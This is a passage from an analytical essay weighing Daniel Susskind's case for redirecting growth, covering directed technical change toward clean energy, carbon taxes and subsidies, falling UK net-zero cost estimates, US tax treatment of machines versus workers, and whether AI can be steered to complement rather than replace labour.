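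A numerical example shows why a market left alone may keep improving dirty technology. Suppose clean technology is a quarter as productive as dirty, research is equally likely to succeed in either, and α is one third. Clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes, so a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of dirty inputs leads producers to use 3 per cent more clean inputs relative to dirty ones. Clean inputs are scarcer and therefore more expensive, which multiplies the profit from clean research relative to dirty by 4. Lower productivity divides it by 4, which cancels this out. But the clean sector employs about a sixth as many workers as the dirty one, so clean research earns about a sixth as much. Researchers therefore improve dirty machines, which widens the productivity gap.

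To reverse this, a government would have to raise the profit from clean research more than sixfold. Had it acted when clean technology was half as productive as dirty, raising the profit about two and a half times would have been enough. Delay therefore makes the subsidy more expensive, even without counting the extra pollution. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, its own market attracts researchers and the subsidy can end.

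This optimistic result depends on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. If they are strong substitutes, a temporary subsidy can prevent disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. If they are weaker substitutes, the use of dirty inputs keeps growing even after all research has shifted to clean technology, so government has to intervene permanently. If the economy needs both together, only stopping long-run growth can prevent disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues consider strong substitution the most realistic case, and for electricity it probably is. For fertiliser or land it is much less obvious, and there the same theory could support Parrique's worry about growth, though it would imply stopping growth rather than shrinking the economy.

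The theory also qualifies Susskind's boat analogy. In the model, changing direction slows growth for a time because researchers leave the more advanced technology to work on one that has to catch up. In a variant where research can only make existing machines less polluting, the subsidies must be permanent, and they also lower long-run growth.

There is good evidence for the basic mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research which found that American air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable, then more energy-efficient after oil prices jumped. They also cite a study of patents from 1970 to 1994, which found that energy prices influenced how many energy-saving inventions people patented. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), finds "ample evidence" that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices.

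### Is a carbon tax enough?

In a passage Parrique quotes, Susskind calls a carbon tax an obvious starting point and, "if large enough, a possible ending point". The model by Acemoglu and colleagues partly supports him, since a high enough tax can redirect research without any other policy. But they find that a tax works best combined with research subsidies, because there are two problems to solve. Polluters do not pay for the harm they do now, and inventors do not receive the full benefit their work brings to later inventors. A tax that has to solve both problems must usually be higher than one that deals only with pollution, so it cuts present consumption more than necessary.

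Susskind told the NZ Herald that a tax of about $100 a tonne by 2030 would meet the world's climate ambitions, but that it might not be politically feasible. Research subsidies would allow a lower tax, so they matter politically as well as for efficiency. He favours subsidies in general, and much more spending on research, so his full programme is closer to the theory than the remark about an ending point is.

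### Does the fall in climate costs support him?

Susskind's main evidence that societies can redirect growth is a fall in the estimated cost of cutting emissions. In his 2024 essay, he writes that in 2008 the British economist Nicholas Stern put the cost of cutting emissions by 80 per cent at 2 per cent of GDP, and that by 2020 the Climate Change Committee put the cost of eliminating them at 0.5 per cent. He attributes the fall to two decades of taxes, subsidies, regulations and changing social norms.

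Stern's estimates were for the whole world, while the Committee's is for Britain alone. In slides he presented at the Foundation for Science and Technology (2006), Stern put the cost of holding greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million at 1 per cent of GDP in 2050. The range was wide, and at its lower end climate action would save money. He doubled the figure to 2 per cent in 2008 because, according to IEMA's *Cost of tackling global climate change has doubled, warns Stern* (2008), new evidence that the climate was changing faster called for sharper cuts. BusinessGreen's *Stern claims cost of curbing climate change has doubled* also describes the 2 per cent as a share of global GDP.

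A fairer comparison is between estimates from 2008 and 2020. Building Engineer's *Low-carbon cost* reports that when Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, the government expected an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 to cost about 2 per cent of GDP. The Climate Change Committee's *Building back better* (2020) put the cost of net zero, a stricter goal, at less than 1 per cent of GDP throughout the following thirty years. That figure is less precise than Susskind's 0.5 per cent, but it also shows a fall in the expected cost.

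The Committee's newest estimate supports his case more strongly. The Committee expects the rest of the path to net zero to cost an average of about £4 billion a year between 2025 and 2050, which Lempriere (2026), in *CCC*, puts at less than 0.2 per cent of GDP. When it varied its assumptions about fuel prices, technology costs and other matters, the result stayed between 0 and 0.5 per cent. However, the £4 billion is a net figure, £26 billion a year in investment minus £22 billion in savings, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter from the Committee's chair. Britain has to find the money for investment first, and much of the saving comes later. The estimate also compares net zero with making no further emissions cuts, so it leaves out what Britain has already spent.

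Even with these corrections, expected costs in Britain have fallen a great deal while the target has become stricter. It is harder to say how much of this came from deliberate policy. Susskind's most striking example is a 200-fold fall in the price of solar technology. He sometimes applies the same number to the cost of solar electricity, but panels are only part of the cost of a solar plant. He also dates the fall from the 1970s, when solar power was a last resort for lighthouses and spacecraft. If the fall took 45 years, it averaged about 11 per cent a year, and some of it came before the two decades of intervention that he credits.

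Parrique calls the step from cheap solar panels to greener growth in general a "faulty generalisation". Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy consumers use worldwide, and most of the rest comes from oil, gas and coal. Cheap solar power also doesn't guarantee that people will burn less fossil fuel. This objection corresponds to the theory's weak-substitutes case, where dirty energy grows along with clean energy.

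For carbon, Susskind has a better answer to Parrique's objection than solar panels. The Committee's 2020 estimate fell because of cheaper offshore wind and new low-carbon options in every sector, and its current plan extends electricity to much more of transport, heating and industry. But this doesn't show that equally cheap substitutes will appear for whatever is destroying habitats, so the objection still holds there.

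Thomas, like Parrique, complains that the policy is familiar, since governments already tax carbon and subsidise renewable energy. But a familiar policy can still be worth expanding, and Susskind needs the existing policies as evidence that the method works. His proposal to steer technology towards fairness, good work and respect for place is newer. Governments can tax carbon because they can measure it in tonnes, but they have no comparable unit for the harm done to a town when its main employer closes. Susskind gives few details of what they would tax or subsidise instead.

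### More ideas as well as different ones

Susskind also wants growth to be faster, which for him means discovering more ideas. He makes four proposals:

- **Reform intellectual property.** He thinks current law protects past inventors too much at the expense of people who could build on their work. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has not changed for over half a century.
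- **Spend more on research.** Israel, the world leader, spends 5.4 per cent of its GDP on research and development, while Alphabet, Huawei and Meta each spend more than 15 per cent of their revenue.
- **Let more people invent.** He cites an estimate that the United States could quadruple innovation if women, racial minorities and children from poor families invented at the same rate as white men from rich ones.
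- **Use technology to make discoveries.** His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Susskind's comparison with companies is weak, as he partly admits. He picked three that do an unusual amount of research, and a country also has to run farms and schools. The third proposal is more persuasive because it could both raise growth and reduce inequality.

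The first proposal may conflict with his plan for redirecting technology. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, researchers develop clean machines because patents let them profit from their inventions. Weaker patents would spread clean technology faster, including to poor countries, but they would also reduce the reward for inventing it, so more of that reward would have to come from public money. Susskind accepts that more ideas alone will not resolve the growth dilemma. Extra researchers would follow the same incentives as existing ones, so they would improve dirty technology wherever it is still more profitable.

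## Can AI be steered in the same way?

Susskind wants researchers to use AI to find more ideas, which would speed up growth and calls for more AI. But he also counts AI among the technologies that threaten work and political life, and addressing those threats calls for a different kind of AI.

### AI as a source of ideas

Susskind calls using technology to make discoveries the most radical of his four proposals for faster growth. AlphaFold can calculate the shapes of millions of proteins in minutes, whereas he says a human researcher would spend a whole PhD on one.

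Somebody still has to test what AI suggests, however. A protein's shape may help researchers choose a promising drug, but only experiments and trials can show whether the drug is safe and works. If AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, governments that want more growth from AI will have to pay for laboratories and trials as well as computing power.

Susskind also thinks copyright law holds AI back by giving too much protection to the material AI systems learn from and too little to what they produce. The first complaint follows from his belief that people should be freer to reuse old ideas, but the second fits that belief poorly, because stronger rights over AI's output would restrict anyone who wanted to build on it. Weaker protection for training material would also make AI cheaper to develop, including systems that take work from the writers and illustrators they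 learned from, so his two aims for AI conflict here.

### How technology destroys and creates work

In his Gresham lecture *The Economics of Work and Technology*, Susskind (2025) treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Technology substitutes for people when it displaces them from a task, and complements them when it raises demand for their work at other tasks. For example, software that drafts contracts substitutes for lawyers at drafting. If it also makes legal help cheap enough for many more people to buy, it complements lawyers at giving advice.

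The Luddites, who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution, saw that machines displace workers but missed the complementing effect, which has so far been stronger, so there has always been enough work. In *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Susskind argues that economists later made a different mistake. They assumed that a machine had to copy human reasoning, so they thought tasks that rely on judgement nobody can write down as rules were safe from automation. These tasks included driving and medical diagnosis, both of which AI can now do by finding patterns in data. Susskind therefore sets no fixed limit on what machines can do and expects them to keep taking on more tasks, a process he calls "task encroachment".

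For the near future, Susskind worries less about a shortage of jobs than about bad jobs and people who cannot take the jobs that exist. They may lack the skills or live in the wrong place, or the work may conflict with their identity.

### Do taxes favour machines?

If incentives shape what people invent, as they did with clean energy, taxes on workers and machines should affect which of the two effects is stronger. Susskind said in *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, a 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, that the United States has taxed hiring a worker more heavily than using a machine every year since 1981.

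He named no study, but the likely source is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), whose data go back to the early 1980s. It estimates the effective tax on labour at 25.5 per cent, mostly payroll and income tax, or 33.5 per cent including the benefits people lose when they find work. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half the fall before 2017 came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of machines from their taxable profits sooner.

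These rates are less comparable than they look because the tax on labour applies to everything the employer pays, whereas the tax on a machine applies only to the return left after wear and tear. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and loses 13.9 per cent of its value a year, the average for equipment, and its owner wants a 4 per cent return after tax. Without taxes, the machine would cost $17,900 a year. Suppose a worker would do the same job for $17,900 in take-home pay.

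| Tax rates | Machine's cost per year | Worker's cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $17,900 | $17,900 |
| 2000: 20% on machines, 25.5% on labour | $18,900 | $24,030 |
| 2010s: 10% and 25.5% | $18,340 | $24,030 |
| After 2017: 5% and 25.5% | $18,110 | $24,030 |
| Equal rates of 25.5% | $19,270 | $24,030 |

At the rates of the 2010s, tax adds about $6,100 to the cost of the worker and $440 to the cost of the machine. The machine would still be much cheaper if both were taxed at the same rate, although its price already includes some tax on the wages of the people who built it. In this example, cutting the tax on labour would do far more to close the gap than raising the tax on machines.

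Later tax law first narrowed the gap and then widened it again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), companies could deduct the full cost of equipment immediately from 2018 to 2022, but only 40 per cent of it by 2025. That year Congress permanently restored the full deduction, which cut the effective tax rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 per cent and on packaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 per cent. The Service's method differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues, so its rates don't exactly continue their series, but the direction is clear. The effect on behaviour is probably modest, because the Service expects the faster deductions to raise business investment by only about 1.4 per cent.

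The Cato Institute's Adam Michel rejects the comparison in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. He argues that companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct the cost of machines in the year they buy them treats the two equally. He adds that investors pay tax on dividends and capital gains, and that average tax rates on investment generally fall between the mid-20s and mid-30s. But average rates include tax on past investments, and the Congressional Research Service warns in *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) that they can be misleading about new investments. The agency's own low estimates include the taxes that investors pay.

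Michel has a better argument about who bears payroll tax. Economists generally think that most of it falls on workers, as lower take-home pay. If that were true of all taxes on labour, the worker in the example would cost the employer $17,900 and take home about $13,300, and tax would give the employer little reason to choose the machine. Susskind therefore has good grounds for saying that the tax code treats machines more lightly than workers, but weaker grounds if he means that this is a main cause of automation.

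### Which taxes would change direction?

A tax on all machines would also fall on machines that make workers more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a narrower tax on automation. A company will automate a task as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper than the worker, even though society then gains almost nothing in productivity and may lose a job. In their model, an automation tax of about 10 per cent would stop companies from automating a task unless doing so cut its cost by more than that. Employment would rise by 1.14 per cent, and the most useful automation would still go ahead.

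If the government could also change ordinary taxes, they would prefer a tax of about 18 per cent on labour and about 27 per cent on capital. Employment would then rise by 4 per cent and no automation tax would be necessary. Overall welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of consumption. These results assume that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as weakly as the supply of labour does, an assumption that both economists who commented on the paper questioned.

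*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why the design of the tax matters. Suppose a company earns $10 million if it automates and $8 million if it does not. A 50 per cent tax on profits leaves it with $5 million or $4 million, so it still automates. In the paper's model, a levy on each automated task can change the decision because it makes automation itself more expensive.

But a tax office would have to know which machines displace people. Lawrence Katz, one of the paper's two commentators, doubts that it could, and expects companies to relabel their equipment to avoid the tax. Simon Johnson, an economist who shared a Nobel prize with Acemoglu, has called a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. Computing power is easier to measure, but the same chips run systems that replace workers and systems that help them, so such a tax would slow AI without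 doing much to change its direction.

The closest parallel with clean energy is in research. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that even ideal taxes may not be enough if past policy has pushed technology too far towards automation. Governments might then have to subsidise the invention of new tasks for people and temporarily discourage research on automation. They do not estimate how large these measures would need to be.

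### Susskind's doubts about steering AI

Susskind is confident about climate technology but more cautious about AI. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he sees some merit in steering AI towards helping workers but does not think it is a "panacea".

One reason is that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do to work. The number of bank tellers in the United States rose after cash machines arrived, even though the machines seemed certain to put them out of work by taking over their job of handing out money. Tellers moved to selling financial products and giving advice, and a growing economy created more demand for both. Susskind knows of no real body of research that could have predicted this.

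A technology's effect on workers can also change after people adopt it. Satellite navigation complements human drivers by helping them find their way through an unfamiliar city. Once cars drive themselves, it complements the car instead. A government that had subsidised satellite navigation to help taxi drivers would then have helped to replace them.

Carbon is much easier to deal with than AI because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A government can tax it without predicting how people will use the engine it came from. The effect of AI on work depends on how employers use it, which rivals they face and what customers do with the money they save. Katz cites French research in which automation raised employment only in industries exposed to foreign competition, so a tax meant to protect jobs could destroy some there.

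Susskind's remaining doubt is moral. Most people get their income from work, and many also find meaning in it. But many others dislike their jobs, and a society could distribute income in some other way, so some writers would welcome machines that replace people. Susskind does not settle in the interview whether this would be desirable, but the question is an obvious one for the citizens' panels he proposes for other conflicts between economic goals.

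The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a stronger case for steering, which Korinek summarises in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*. He would cut taxes on labour, judge publicly funded research partly by its likely effect on workers, give workers a say in which technologies their employers adopt, and teach developers how their design choices affect jobs. His example of a helpful technology is an augmented-reality device that guides a less skilled worker through a complex task step by step, and his example of a harmful one is the autonomous vehicle.

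Susskind's problem applies to both examples. Katz suggests that driverless lorries could make long-distance transport cheap enough to create new markets and more work in logistics and short-haul driving. And a device that can guide a person through every step of a task might later guide a robot. Korinek's best answer is to give workers a say, because this does not depend on a forecast. Workers can object to a system once they see what it does and press their employer to use it differently.

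Commercial pressure is a problem for both of them. When the podcast's host, Gus Docker, suggested that companies gain most by replacing workers outright, Susskind said this was not the limit he had in mind and turned to the difficulty of prediction. Docker later argued that competition between companies, and between governments, would push people out of important decisions, and that people would struggle to get back in. Susskind replied that moral and cultural objections already restrain the use of technology, perhaps more than technical limits do. That may be true today, but it doesn't show that the objections would hold if ignoring them became much more profitable.

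### Does steering survive his own forecast?

In an April 2026 lecture, *A World Without Work*, Susskind goes further and suggests that the technical progress that strengthens the substituting effect might also weaken the complementing one, because machines could take over the new tasks as well. Demand for human work would then end in "a withering". He thinks this is possible but not inevitable.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington technology think-tank ITIF, argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. History supports this, but in the past machines could not do most of the new work. Susskind argues that this may change.

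Susskind told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that some tasks might remain for people even if machines became better than them at everything. One reason is comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do what they are relatively best at. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons, while a person can manage one of either. Every lesson the AI teaches means 10 fewer reports, while every lesson the person teaches means only one fewer, so it is efficient for the person to teach. But if an hour of the AI's time costs $20, it can offer lessons at $2 each, so a person who teaches one lesson an hour can earn no more than $2. Susskind accepts this gap in the argument and says that having something useful to do is different from having well-paid work.

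People may also prefer a human for some tasks. Crowds still watch the best chess players, although computers beat them all. Diners at a Michelin-starred restaurant were furious to learn that their coffee came from capsules, because they thought they were paying for a barista's craft. At the end of life, the mere presence of another person may matter. These preferences could weaken if machines became good enough. The preference for watching people compete also supports few jobs, because few people can be champions.

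People may also think a human ought to do certain tasks, such as sentencing a criminal. Whether this limit lasts depends on the reason for it. People who want human judges because they reach better verdicts should change their minds once a machine does better, but those who think only a fellow human has the right to imprison a person need not, however good the machine becomes. Susskind wonders whether many people would keep the second view as the machines improved.

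These limits matter for steering because taxes work only while people and machines cost roughly the same. In the earlier example, abolishing every tax on labour would cut the worker's cost from about $24,000 to $17,900. That could save the job from a machine that costs $18,000 a year, but not from an AI system that costs $2,000. A law that reserves sentencing for human judges does not depend on the price of AI, so it could still work when taxes no longer do, but it would protect only a small share of today's jobs.

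Korinek deals with this by dividing the task into two periods. He thinks governments should steer AI towards helping workers now, which would allow time to build institutions that can support people without wages. If machines eventually do nearly everything more cheaply, he would phase out work and pay everyone an income that rises with the earnings of capital. This plan fits Susskind's forecast better than steering alone, and it doesn't require knowing when the second period will begin.

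Supporting the people AI replaces also requires tax revenue from somewhere other than wages, and growth driven by AI may bring in less revenue than earlier growth did. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which an AI boom improves the public finances by less than one might expect, because income moves from workers to capital, which is taxed more lightly.

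Susskind foresees problems in such a world besides how to share out income. In his April lecture he asks how people without jobs would contribute to society and find meaning, and what to do about the political power of large technology companies. Redistribution could replace lost wages, but it would not by itself give people a purpose or make the companies less powerful.

He is nevertheless optimistic, largely because of education. In 2025 he was writing a book called *What Should My Children Do?*, and he told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that schools and universities should spend about a third of their time teaching students to use AI well. This could help with the skill mismatches he expects in the near future, but it would help much less if demand for human work had shrunk greatly. It also adapts people to the technology, although his larger argument is that societies should do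 the opposite.
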